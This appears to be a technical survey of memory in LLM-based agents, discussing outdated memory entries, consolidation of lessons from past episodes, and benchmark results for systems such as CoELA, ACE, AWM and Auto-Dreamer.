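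TEPA's success rate of 0.95 over the 40 tasks of the reversal phase means two failures per run, and Zhou and colleagues report that errors cluster just after the change. But fixed code, rather than a language model, chose the tools in this test. A capable model might notice repeated failures and try something else, so old entries could do less harm in practice.

TEPA also depends on entries having the correct keys. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, its score during the reversal fell to 0.78. On a much longer history of facts, TEPA answered none of the questions correctly, while a method that kept every entry scored 0.35. A thousand updates to a store of a million entries take about half a millisecond, but that doesn't include working out the key from free text, for which most agents would need a model call.

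### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add a date to each entry | Almost none | The model may still use the older entry, and a newer one can be wrong |
| Overwrite the old entry | Finding the entry to replace | A wrong report destroys a correct record |
| Retire the old entry | Matching new evidence to old entries, often with a model call | Misses conflicts between entries that seem unrelated |
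| Check entries before planning | Model calls and tokens | Misses changes that the agent has no current information about |
| Look again before acting | Time, movement or a question to someone | The agent may fail to recognise an object that is still there |

#### Dates

Adding dates to memory entries is the obvious first step for CoELA, whose prompt doesn't show when Alice last saw Bob. But a model can still pick the older entry. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the old version of the fact was absent. When the old version replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every error was the outdated answer.

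Part of this effect probably comes from training. The facts presented as current were often false in reality. For example, the current version named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the outdated version named the real author, Pierre Beaumarchais. Training gives a model no such information about where Bob put an iPod. Both models are also small, and the larger one was much less affected.

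Software can compare the dates instead. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026), a language model lists the candidate facts and a separate step applies an explicit rule to choose between them. On a long history of changing facts, this method answered 93% of single-fact questions correctly with GPT-4o. The rule added only 2 points on average, and most of the benefit came from having the model list the facts before an answer was chosen.

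A more gradual method is to let new entries weaken old ones. In *FadeMem* (2026), a contradicted entry loses strength according to how much older it is than the new one:

new strength = old strength × exp(−ρ × d)

Here d is the age difference divided by a set number of days, capped at 1, and ρ controls how strong the effect is. If ρ is 1, a single contradiction leaves an entry with at least 37% of its strength.

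All these methods assume that newer information is better. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes a case where an official calendar listed a meeting in Room B, but a stale note with a later date listed it in Room A. The model followed the note. An entry's date shows when someone wrote it, but the writer may have been repeating old information.

#### Overwriting or keeping both versions

Overwriting suits a robot's record of its own position, which the robot measures again at every step. It is riskier when reports come from several sources. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for the same object, with nothing to show which was right until a later check. Before that check, a store that overwrites returns one location without marking it as disputed, and that location is right only by chance. A system that recorded both locations as disputed, and then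 stored the result of the check, answered 97.9% of questions correctly afterwards. A system that kept all the reports and relied on the model to reconcile them answered 57.1% correctly.

While a dispute stays open, the agent has no definite answer. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses fixed rules to decide which of several agents' entries to accept. The rules reduced wrong replacements by 68% on one benchmark and 45% on another compared with overwriting, but settled fewer cases.

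An agent can handle conflicting entries better if its memory records where each one came from. *WorldLines* (2026) describes a memory for household robots that labels what the robot saw separately from what someone told it. These labels would let a robot rely on its own later sighting over an earlier report, as would CoBel-World's separate record of a partner's beliefs.

#### Retiring entries and what depends on them

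Retiring an entry keeps it available in case the agent was wrong to drop it, but other entries may have been based on it. If a user moves to another city, saved restaurant suggestions and assumptions about the commute may be out of date too. *PACMI* therefore records which entries depend on others, and re-evaluates them when their source changes. In CoELA, a plan to collect the iPods depends on the map entry for their location. If Alice learns that Bob has taken them, the program should drop both the entry and the plan.

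#### Checking before planning

In batches of ten, a review like Sun and Zhang's takes seven model calls and about 3,100 tokens for 64 claims. Reviewing each claim separately takes 64 calls and 18,700 tokens, but it raised GPT-4o's F1 only from 0.914 to 0.941. In CoELA, the review could compare the map with the latest messages and camera image, but it couldn't detect a change in a room that nobody has visited or mentioned since.

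#### Looking again before acting

An agent can also check memories against their source records, but it has to choose which ones to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave sixteen models six stored memories and let them check the source records for two. One memory stated a constraint that a later record had withdrawn. The models checked this memory in only about a fifth of the episodes, apparently because it seemed settled, and in about 75% of episodes they made a decision that fitted the outdated constraint. Using one of the two checks on this memory lowered that rate by 61 to 74 percentage points. However, the experimenters knew which memory was critical, which an agent normally wouldn't.

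Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, base the choice on the action. An old address may be good enough for posting routine documents but not for shipping something valuable. Suppose an address has a 28% chance of being wrong. A perfectly reliable check costs 1 unit, and not shipping at all costs 5. If a mistake would cost L, the expected costs are:

ship without checking = 0.28 × L

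check, and ship only if the address is right = 1 + 0.28 × 5 = 2.4

For documents with L = 4, the expected loss from sending without a check is 1.12, so the agent should send them unchecked. For an item with L = 100, the expected loss is 28, so the agent should check first. If the check is unreliable and the loss from a mistake is large enough, it may be best not to send the item at all.

Their system, AMV-Guard, applies this reasoning to actions that rest on several stored facts. In a simulated set of software tools, acting without checks led to harm in 69% of cases, and checking everything led to harm in 28%. AMV-Guard reduced the rate to 7% with 38% less checking than checking everything. Some facts in the test couldn't be checked and some checks gave wrong results, which probably explains why checking everything wasn't safer. AMV-Guard could also decline to act, and it allowed only 44%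 of proposed actions.

An agent can check a memory entry most easily when the evidence is already in front of it. *PreAct* (2026), an agent that operates a computer, saves successful procedures as programs and compares the live screen with the expected one before each step. A robot may have to cross the house to make a similar comparison.

A robot that returns to check a remembered object can still get a misleading result. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026) sent a four-legged robot back to places where it had seen particular objects and used an image-reading model to look for them. The model often missed objects that were still there. Looking again from nearly the same spot tended to repeat the error, and in some cases the series of misses was identical whether the object was present or not. DynaMem's deletion rule avoids this problem because it uses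 depth readings to test whether a space is empty, which doesn't require recognising the object.

Shrote and colleagues treat whether an object is gone and whether to keep going back for it as separate questions. When their robot doesn't find an object at its stored location, it stops treating that location as a destination and explores elsewhere. It counts further misses as new evidence only if it has moved at least half a metre or turned at least 20 degrees. It never deletes the entry, and a later sighting restores it.

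In three trials, a version without memory of its earlier misses chose the same failed location each time, while the new method chose somewhere else to search. An operator drove the robot over long distances, so the trials tested its choice of destination, not the whole search. One drawback of the rule is that a single miss stops the robot from returning, so if it fails to find an object that is still in place, it can stop looking there until it happens to see the object again.

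## General lessons drawn from past episodes

When an agent's record of past tasks is too long for the prompt, searching it only partly solves the problem, because much of the record is repetitive. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate nine simulated apps. On five different tasks, an agent learns from its mistakes that an app returns long lists one page at a time, and makes a note each time. A search for the five most similar notes could then return the same advice five times and nothing else.

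Consolidation is meant to prevent this by merging such notes into one general lesson, which can also help with a task that doesn't closely resemble any earlier one.

### How agents write lessons

The characters in *Generative Agents* periodically reflect on their memories. The language model draws general conclusions from stored entries, and the program adds them to the same memory stream, so the original observations stay available.

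Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), a 2024 system, looks for sequences of actions that recur in successful episodes. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its instructions to the model. The model must write each recurring sequence as a workflow of at least two steps, with placeholders for whatever varies, such as "go to {receptacle}, open {receptacle}". In that paper's version, the model works from up to five recent successes per task type.

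ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) maintains a list of advice called a playbook. After an attempt at a task, a model examines what happened and makes small changes to the list. The changes are small because a model that rewrites a whole document tends to shorten it and lose accumulated detail.

Jayaram and colleagues at IBM have a language model write one to three lessons per episode. Their program groups similar lessons, and the model merges two of them only if following one amounts to following the other. Each guideline includes a count of the lessons behind it. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 147 episodes produced 290 lessons, which the model merged into 191 guidelines. Because 144 of these guidelines came from just one lesson each, this cautious method reduced the number of entries by only about a third.

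### How a lesson loses its condition

Suppose Alice finds four target objects in the office, 150 frames from the bed where she has to deliver them. She can carry two things at a time, so without a container she would need two trips to the bed and one back, which would take 450 frames. Instead she spends 100 frames fetching a basket, puts three objects in it, carries the fourth in her other hand and arrives after 250 frames. The table shows how the stored record of this invented episode might change if CoELA consolidated its log.

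| Stage | Stored text |
|---|---|
| Episode | Four targets in the office, 150 frames from the bed. Fetched a basket in 100 frames and delivered everything in one trip. |
| First lesson | If more than two targets are in a room far from the bed, fetch a container first. |
| After merging with other lessons | Fetch a container before collecting objects. |

In a later episode, the last two pens are 50 frames from the bed, and the nearest basket would take 100 frames to fetch. Alice could deliver both pens by hand in 50 frames, but if she follows the merged lesson and fetches the basket first, she needs 150. She would not have fetched it if she had followed the first lesson, which included the number of targets and the distance.

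She may still finish in time. Her log would then contain another successful episode with a basket, and the next round of consolidation could count it as further support for the rule.

Jayaram and colleagues found a real lesson with a similar fault. The lesson was to keep requesting pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. This works if the agent knows the limit, but it assumed 20 when the app's default was 5. It received five items, concluded that it had reached the last page and missed the rest. The lesson had a high count because many separate episodes had led to it. A person fixed it by adding an instruction to set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty. Success on the hardest AppWorld tasks then rose from 66.7% to 73.0%.

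AWM's workflows can lack a condition from the start. In one type of task in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, the agent has to find something such as an animal, "focus" on it and move it to a box. Focusing on the wrong object ends the task. Ye and colleagues describe an episode in which AWM's workflows included steps for focusing on an object and picking it up, but not for recognising the right one. The agent started in a kitchen, immediately focused on a banana and failed.

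AWM solved 21 of 80 tasks of this type. Auto-Dreamer, Ye and colleagues' memory system, solved 58 with a store of about the same size. Auto-Dreamer learns from failures as well as successes, and its store included a warning to identify the target before focusing on anything. AWM had no such warning because it builds its workflows only from successes.

Auto-Dreamer's lessons can be too general. One task in a household game was to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp, but the clock and the lamp were on different desks. The memory store contained a general procedure for examining objects but no locations, and the agent kept returning to the wrong desk. An untrained version of Auto-Dreamer, which kept more details, did better on this type of task.

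### Scores that rise and then fall

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's scores change as it keeps revising its lessons. In ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 mini revised its lessons after every four episodes. Scores peaked around step 20 and declined through step 100 at every memory size, in some cases to below the score without memory.

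In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent using AWM scored 0.64 when its workflows came from 8 episodes and 0.20 when they came from 128, the same score as an agent with no memory. In one WebShop memory, a single workflow led the agent to keep clicking to the next page instead of buying anything, and removing that workflow raised the success rate.

The order of updates affected results even when the episodes were the same. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, lessons the model built up batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than lessons it wrote from the whole collection at once. Scores fell faster when a batch mixed different types of task. The model reads its existing lessons whenever it writes new ones, so early mistakes probably influence later versions.

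The clearest test uses ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver works out from examples how one coloured grid becomes another. In Zhang and colleagues' version, each puzzle combines a way of selecting shapes, such as those inside a frame, with a change to make to them, such as recolouring or mirroring. The model learned from correct solutions, so any errors in the lessons it drew can't have come from errors in the episodes.

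GPT-5.4 had solved 19 puzzles without memory, but after ten rounds of updating its lessons one puzzle at a time, it solved about 54% of those puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the results in the body show that it is the share solved.) When the model instead wrote its lessons with all the puzzles in view, it still solved every one after 50 rounds. The damage therefore seems to come more from revising lessons with little of the evidence at hand than from the number of revisions.

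### How much selection explains

Zhang and colleagues picked these 19 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, so some of the successes may have been luck. They therefore ran a larger experiment ten times, using 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory.

| Memory | Average share solved | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
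| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The average of 58.5% confirms that solving a puzzle once was weak evidence that GPT-5.4 could solve it reliably, so the fall from 100% to 54% probably overstates the harm.

The last column has the same problem. The score of 33 out of 33 without memory follows from how Zhang and colleagues chose the puzzles. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle, it has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row, so it would probably have missed a few puzzles even in a fresh set of ten runs without memory. Their choice also excluded any puzzles that the model could solve only with its lessons.

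None of this explains the drop from 55.1% after one pass to 38.5% after ten passes. Both figures come from runs with memory on the same puzzles, and the gap is about three times the typical variation between runs. The difference between no memory and one pass is small enough to be due to chance.

Newer models showed a similar pattern when they had full control of their memory. Zhang and colleagues let four of them inspect, revise or delete any entry through OpenCode, a coding agent.

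| Backbone | No memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so some later decline is expected. Compared with no memory, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points lower, GLM 5.2 ended where it started, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points higher. The test set apparently had 50 puzzles, so a 10-point difference is five puzzles. These results support the finding that the benefit of lessons shrinks with continued updating, but they don't show that lessons usually end up worse than no memory.

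### Rewriting lessons or keeping the episodes

To find out which part of an update causes the harm, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each step.

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
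| Keep the original episodes and write no lessons | 76.6% |

They call rewriting the most damaging step, but forbidding it raised accuracy by only 7 points. Hiding the old lessons as well raised it by another 20, so the influence of old lessons on new ones seems to have mattered more in this test. Deleting lessons helped, which fits the idea that a few bad entries cause much of the harm.

Keeping the episodes was also a strong alternative elsewhere. The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed by ACE, AWM and agents that had summarised logs of past episodes in their prompts.

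| Benchmark | Backbone | No memory | Episode logs | ACE | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4 mini | 54 | 90 | 79 | 65 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5 mini | 52 | 81 | 60 | 48 |
| ALFWorld | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 | 81 |
| AppWorld | GPT-5.4 mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| AppWorld | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 68 |

The logs did best in five of the six rows, but they had an advantage because the whole collection fitted into the prompt. An agent with thousands of episodes would have to choose some of them, and Zhang and colleagues agree that it will eventually need general lessons. They recommend keeping the original episodes as evidence and consolidating only when there is a reason to, instead of after every task.

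### Errors that return through the log

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop like the one in the basket example. A faulty lesson influences an agent's actions, the log records them, and a model that later reads the log writes the same lesson again. This could happen even if someone had deleted the original lesson in the meantime. This goes further than copying retrieved episodes, because the error becomes a general rule again.

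Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores only what happened. Before each task, the agent retrieves up to five similar past episodes and uses them in one of four ways:

- read them as they are
- extract patterns of action from the successes
- draw up an overall plan from the successes
- work out from the failures what to avoid

The agent discards its advice after each task. It writes new advice for each later task with that task in mind, so a condition such as the distance to the bed is less likely to be left out. The log can still pass on an error, because it records actions that the advice influenced.

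To choose among the four methods, the program looks at up to ten similar past tasks and gives each method a score:

score = average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar tasks, n is the number of those tasks that used the method, and c controls how much the program experiments. The reward is the task's result minus a small penalty for each extra model call, and the average gives more weight to recent and closely matching tasks. Suppose c is 0.2 and there are ten similar tasks. If planning has an average reward of 0.80 from six uses, its score is 0.80 + 0.12 = 0.92. If learning from failures has a reward of 0.70 from one use, its score is 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00, so the program tries it again.

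Wang and colleagues compared this design with stored episodes, stored lessons and both together. The baseline without memory was ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. The table gives the percentage of new tasks completed after ten rounds of learning, averaged over three runs.

| Backbone | Benchmark | No memory | Episodes | Lessons | Both | Temporary advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
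| Llama 4 Scout | ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| | WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| | ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| | WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| | ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| | WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
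| | ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

In the paper's main table, stored episodes beat stored lessons in seven of the nine rows, but stored lessons beat no memory in all nine, so the paper's title is stronger than the table supports. Among these designs, only the combination of episodes and lessons ever did worse than no memory, with Llama 4 Scout in ScienceWorld. Results for ExpeL, an older system that also stores both rules and example episodes, support the title better. With Llama 4 Scout in ALFWorld, ExpeL completed 7.2% of tasks, compared with 29.3% without memory.

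Another experiment tested more directly whether agents do better when their advice is discarded. The agents wrote advice in the same way, but only one version stored it for later tasks. With Llama 4 Scout in ALFWorld, storing the advice lowered success from 54.7% to 26.7%. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the losses were 3 points in ALFWorld and 7 in WebShop. The evidence that flawed lessons cause later flawed lessons is weaker, because Wang and colleagues found only an association between them.

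The size of the lead also depends on the settings, including one that controls how quickly old results lose weight in the choice of method. With Qwen3-Coder-Next in WebShop, the default value of this setting gave 54.0%, while the three other values that Wang and colleagues tried gave 44.7% to 48.7%, all below the 50.7% for stored episodes. If they chose the default because it did best on these tasks, the results in the table are biased in favor of their design.

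### Lessons written with the sources at hand

Auto-Dreamer stores general lessons, but the model that consolidates them can consult the original episodes. After each task, another language model writes short entries and links them to the record of that task. Every five to ten tasks, the consolidating model collects the new entries and any older ones that the agent has recently used. It can search the store and open the linked records. It then writes a new set of entries to replace the ones it collected, and the agent can no longer access anything left out of the new set.

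Ye and colleagues trained this model by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it according to how well an agent performed with the new entries:

reward = performance + α × (performance − performance with some entries hidden)

The second term discourages repetition. If two entries contain the same advice, hiding one barely changes performance, so the duplicate gets no bonus. If hiding entries improves performance, the term becomes negative.

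Two systems can solve the same number of tasks with memory stores of very different sizes. On 96 ScienceWorld tasks about which animals live longest, Auto-Dreamer and LightMem, a system with fixed instructions for consolidation, each solved 48. After 90 tasks, Auto-Dreamer's store had 14 entries and 716 tokens, while LightMem's had 265 entries and 24.5 times as many tokens (17,512). Of LightMem's entries, 49 paraphrased the task instructions, and four were identical notes about the agent holding an orange. The comparison didn't include an agent without memory, so it's unclear how much either store helped with these tasks.

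The next table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed when they started with an empty store. WebArena tests agents on copies of real websites.

| Memory | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 30.8 | 44.6 |
| AWM | 30.2 | 32.8 | 52.0 |
| LightMem | 28.1 | 31.2 | 52.0 |
| Best result of any competing system | 34.1 | 58.4 | 52.0 |
| Auto-Dreamer before training | 31.4 | 59.2 | 46.6 |
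| Auto-Dreamer | 41.1 | 60.2 | 52.3 |

Auto-Dreamer clearly led in ScienceWorld, the only environment it trained on, but its leads in the other two could be due to chance. In the ScienceWorld test of 660 tasks, the model revised parts of its store after every tenth task, about 66 times in all, and the agent still did much better than without memory. Repeated consolidation evidently doesn't always lead to the decline that Zhang and colleagues found. Consolidating after every task or every twentieth task gave worse results in ScienceWorld than consolidating after every tenth. All the agents could retrieve only a few entries at a time, which favours a compact store.

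Hippocam, the agent in *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also keeps the original messages. It replaces finished stretches of work with summaries and later condenses those summaries further, but it can open a summary to recover the details. Zeng and colleagues compared it with ACE and other systems, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. StreamBench consists of series of questions with feedback after each answer. In the last column, the agents had practised only on household tasks before the science tests.

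| Memory | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | StreamBench | ScienceWorld after household practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 66.9 | 69.0 | 48.8 |
| ACE | 97.8 | 91.9 | 75.0 | 62.7 |
| Hippocam | 97.8 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 78.9 |

ACE's playbook improved results in every column, and in ScienceWorld it beat Hippocam by 10 points. The last column is good evidence that some lessons are general, because the agents applied them to a different kind of task.

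A playbook is a poor record of particular facts, though. On the conversations in LoCoMo, the agent with ACE correctly declined to answer all the unanswerable questions but got none of the others right. Access to the original messages helps with questions about particular facts. On a test of changing facts in 64,000 tokens of text, Hippocam scored 41% when it could open its summaries to read the original messages and 27% when it couldn't.

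### How many lessons a model can use

An agent with a store of good lessons must still decide how many to read. Jayaram and colleagues had each model learn from its own AppWorld episodes and then attempt 168 new tasks.

| Backbone | No guidelines | All guidelines | Number of guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 207 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 191 |
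| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 64.6% | 87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% | 199 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 improved as it received more guidelines, from 82.7% with 12 to 85.7% with 47 and 89.3% with all 191. The set of 12 came from an instruction to write a small number of highly relevant rules. These rules read well, but they left out most of the lessons that came from only one episode each, and those lessons turned out to be valuable.

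The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, scored higher with about 29 guidelines selected for each task (55.4%) than with the full set (51.2%). Jayaram and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit from more guidelines and weak ones from a careful selection.

The evidence for the weak models is thin. The difference between 55.4% and 51.2% is seven tasks, and Jayaram and colleagues treat differences under about five as noise. They also chose the best selection by its results on the same 168 tasks. The evidence for strong models is better because the result held up in a different agent, IBM's CUGA. There, GLM-5.3-Flash rose from 87.8% to 93.2% with 164 guidelines but reached only 88.4% with 29. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, gaining 4 points from just 12 guidelines, though nobody tested it with a longer list.

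In these experiments, the model wrote its guidelines from a fixed set of episodes before the test and didn't revise them afterwards. That probably helped, since lessons in ALFWorld were much better when a model wrote them all at once. Jayaram and colleagues say they wouldn't let such a system update itself unattended until it could detect wrong or outdated lessons.

### Cooperation rules in CoELA's transport task

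Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026), in *LLawCo*, applied general lessons to TDW-MAT. Their method puts the lessons both into the prompt and into the model's weights:

1. Two agents attempt a set of training episodes.
2. The language model reads the failures and identifies a reason for each. In one case, an agent kept asking its partner to put objects on a table but never picked any up itself.
3. The model condenses these reasons into at most five "laws", such as keeping an accurate record of where objects are.
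4. It selects successful episodes that follow the laws and writes a justification for each action, based on the most relevant law.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on these examples. During new tasks, it also receives the laws in its prompt.

The table shows the share of objects delivered. RoCo is a simpler design in which the agents talk only at the beginning.

| Backbone | CoELA | RoCo | LLawCo |
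|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 37% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 76% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 66% | 70% |
| Qwen3 14B | 73% | 65% | 80% |

LLawCo outperformed both alternatives with each of the four backbone models. Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 6.8 points over CoELA. The average gain over the better alternative for each backbone is just under 6 points. A pair of rule-based planners delivered 75%, so LLawCo beat them with only two of the four backbones.

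Zhou and colleagues tested how much each part contributes, using Qwen3 14B on a larger household benchmark. The full method completed 74% of the tasks. Without fine-tuning it completed 69%, and without the laws 67%. With laws written by people instead of learned ones, it completed 73%, so the agents may gain more from practising with a few sensible rules than from discovering the rules themselves. With ten laws instead of five, success fell to 67%.

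The laws also change what the agents do. In a TDW-MAT test with 100 prompts, the model chose to send a message 55% of the time without laws and 92% with them. When Zhou and colleagues swapped a law about starting with a plan for one about acting immediately, the figure dropped to 19%. A faulty law could presumably change behaviour just as much. Another TDW-MAT law is called "Prioritize Containers". In the episode Zhou and colleagues use to illustrate it, Alice had found three objects but could carry only two in her hands, so fetching a container first made sense.

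## How much memory helps and what it costs

CoELA's best-known scores come from comparisons with conventional planning programs, which also keep records of the house, so the scores reflect the quality of the whole agent more than that of its memory. Zhang and colleagues also ran CoELA without its memory module, and other researchers have since built tests that an agent can rarely pass without memory.

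### CoELA against conventional planners

CoELA's competitor in TDW-MAT is the rule-based planner. In C-WAH, it is a planner that tries out possible plans in simulation before choosing one.

| Who does the task | Share of targets delivered in TDW-MAT | Steps in C-WAH with objects listed as text | Steps in C-WAH with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planner alone | 0.43 | 111 | 141 |
| Two planners | 0.61 | 75 | 103 |
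| One planner and one CoELA agent | 0.69 | 59 | 94 |
| Two CoELA agents | 0.71 | 57 | 92 |

Two CoELA agents delivered about seven of the ten targets in a TDW-MAT episode, while two planners delivered about six. Most of the gain came from replacing one planner with CoELA.

Zhang and colleagues put CoELA's efficiency improvement at more than 40%, using this formula:

efficiency improvement = difference between two scores / larger of the two scores

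In the text version of C-WAH, two CoELA agents took 57 steps, 49% fewer than the 111 taken by one planner working alone. The 49% includes the benefit of having a second worker of any kind. Two planners took 33% fewer steps than one, and two CoELA agents took 24% fewer than two planners.

The size of this lead is uncertain because TDW-MAT has only 24 test episodes and C-WAH has 10, and CoELA ran each episode once. If one of the ten C-WAH episodes had run to the 250-step limit instead of taking 57 steps, the average would have risen by (250 − 57) / 10 = 19 steps, more than CoELA's lead of 18. CoELA led in both environments and with both kinds of observation, so it is probably better than the planners. But its lead in TDW-MAT is smaller than the 0.14 it gained from perfect object masks, and in the CoBel-World experiments its score ranged from 63% to 81% depending on the backbone.

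### CoELA without its memory

Without the memory module, CoELA needed nearly twice as many steps. If this test used the text version of C-WAH, the average would have been around 110 steps, about as many as a single planner needs when working alone. Three episodes that ran to the step limit would be enough to double a ten-episode average, so memory may have made a large difference in a few tasks and little in the others.

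The test also removed the map, the task progress, the agents' states and both logs together. (Zhang and colleagues evidently kept the code for carrying out actions, since they removed the execution module in a separate test.) Any of these losses could explain much of the delay. Alice has no record of which cabinets she has checked if she lacks a map, and she can't keep to the division of rooms she agreed with Bob without messages. A developer therefore can't tell from this result which store to improve, or whether a shorter log would be enough.

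### Removing memory from other agents

Wan and colleagues removed one module at a time from six embodied agents, some working alone and some in teams.

| Module removed | Steps needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1.61 times as many | 27.7% lower |
| Reflection, which checks whether an action worked | 1.88 times as many | 33.3% lower |
| Communication | Little change | Little change |
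| Execution | Agents reached the step limit | Agents failed their tasks |

It is unclear whether the 27.7% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. For an agent that normally succeeds in 80% of tasks, the success rate without memory would be 58% if the drop is relative and 52% if it is in percentage points. The drop is large either way, and an average over six systems is better evidence than CoELA's single ablation. However, both ablations treat memory as a single block.

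Reflection mattered even more than memory but took up only 8.6% of the running time on average. CoELA has no reflection module, so checking the result of each action might improve it while adding less running time than storing more would.

Wan and colleagues also varied how many past steps three of the systems could store. With more capacity, the agents succeeded more often and took fewer steps, but performance declined slightly when the memory became very large, for example when it held the complete history of states and actions. Simple tasks needed only a small memory, while complex ones benefited from a larger one.

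The authors suggest that this decline occurs because a language model with a very long prompt loses track of details such as earlier actions and object locations, but they did not test this. Another possible cause is that a longer history contains more stale entries. A shorter prompt would help with the first problem, while the second calls for better updating. Wan and colleagues recommend storing fixed facts about the surroundings separately from recent events, which is close to what CoELA does with its map and its short logs.

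### Where CoELA's 18 minutes go

CoELA took about 18 minutes per task with GPT-4. Language-model calls made up 63% of the running time (36.5% for planning, 16.1% for drafting messages and 10.3% for selecting an action). If removing memory reduced CoELA's efficiency as much as it did the average system's, and each step took as long as before, the same task would take about 29 minutes. Shorter prompts would make each step somewhat faster, but probably not by enough to offset the extra steps.

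Drafting messages is a clearer waste, because only 20% of planning steps led to a message being sent. If all drafts take equally long, the unused ones account for about 13% of the running time, or a little over two minutes per task. Wan and colleagues suggest having the planner decide whether to communicate before the model drafts a message. This would save most of that time, but the planner would have to judge the value of a message without seeing it.

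When each agent plans for itself, as in CoELA, the number of model calls and tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so a team of four needs about four times as many as a team of two. Each agent's dialogue is also added to the others' prompts. In CoELA and a similar system, success improved as the team grew, then fell as the agents repeated one another's suggestions.

### Notes, descriptions or images

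A robot may fail a task because it forgot something, misread an image or planned badly. Guo and colleagues point out that the final result doesn't show which of these happened. *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, MeMoREval, that separates these causes better.

Each of its 53 tasks has two phases. In the first, a simulated robot follows a script through an office, a photography studio, a home or a clinic while its memory module records what happens. The robot might see someone put a mug in a cabinet, or hear a user say which mug is theirs. The module has to select what to keep without information about later requests.

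In the second phase, the language model starts with an empty context and receives a request, such as a question about the mug or an instruction to fetch it. It can retrieve stored images or other records up to five times. It gets no new observations and must submit its whole plan at once, so a robot that has forgotten where the mug is can't find it by opening every cabinet.

The model completed 3 of the 53 tasks without memory and all 53 when given the relevant facts in writing. It could therefore plan the tasks, so its failures with a memory module must come mainly from what the memory kept or how the model found and interpreted it.

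The table shows the results with Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged over five ways of organising the notes and three runs of each. The version in the top row keeps only text notes, and the others add something to them. The writing costs exclude the one method that stores notes without a language model.

| What the memory keeps | Tasks completed | Cost of writing 1,000 steps | Cost of reading per successful action request |
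|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes only | 39% | $9.30 | $0.055 |
| Image descriptions, up to 64 tokens | 56% | $11.08 | $0.062 |
| Image descriptions, up to 1,024 tokens | 60% | $12.09 | $0.051 |
| Camera images | 70% | $9.30 | $0.047 |
| Camera images and scene graphs | 75% | $9.30 | $0.049 |

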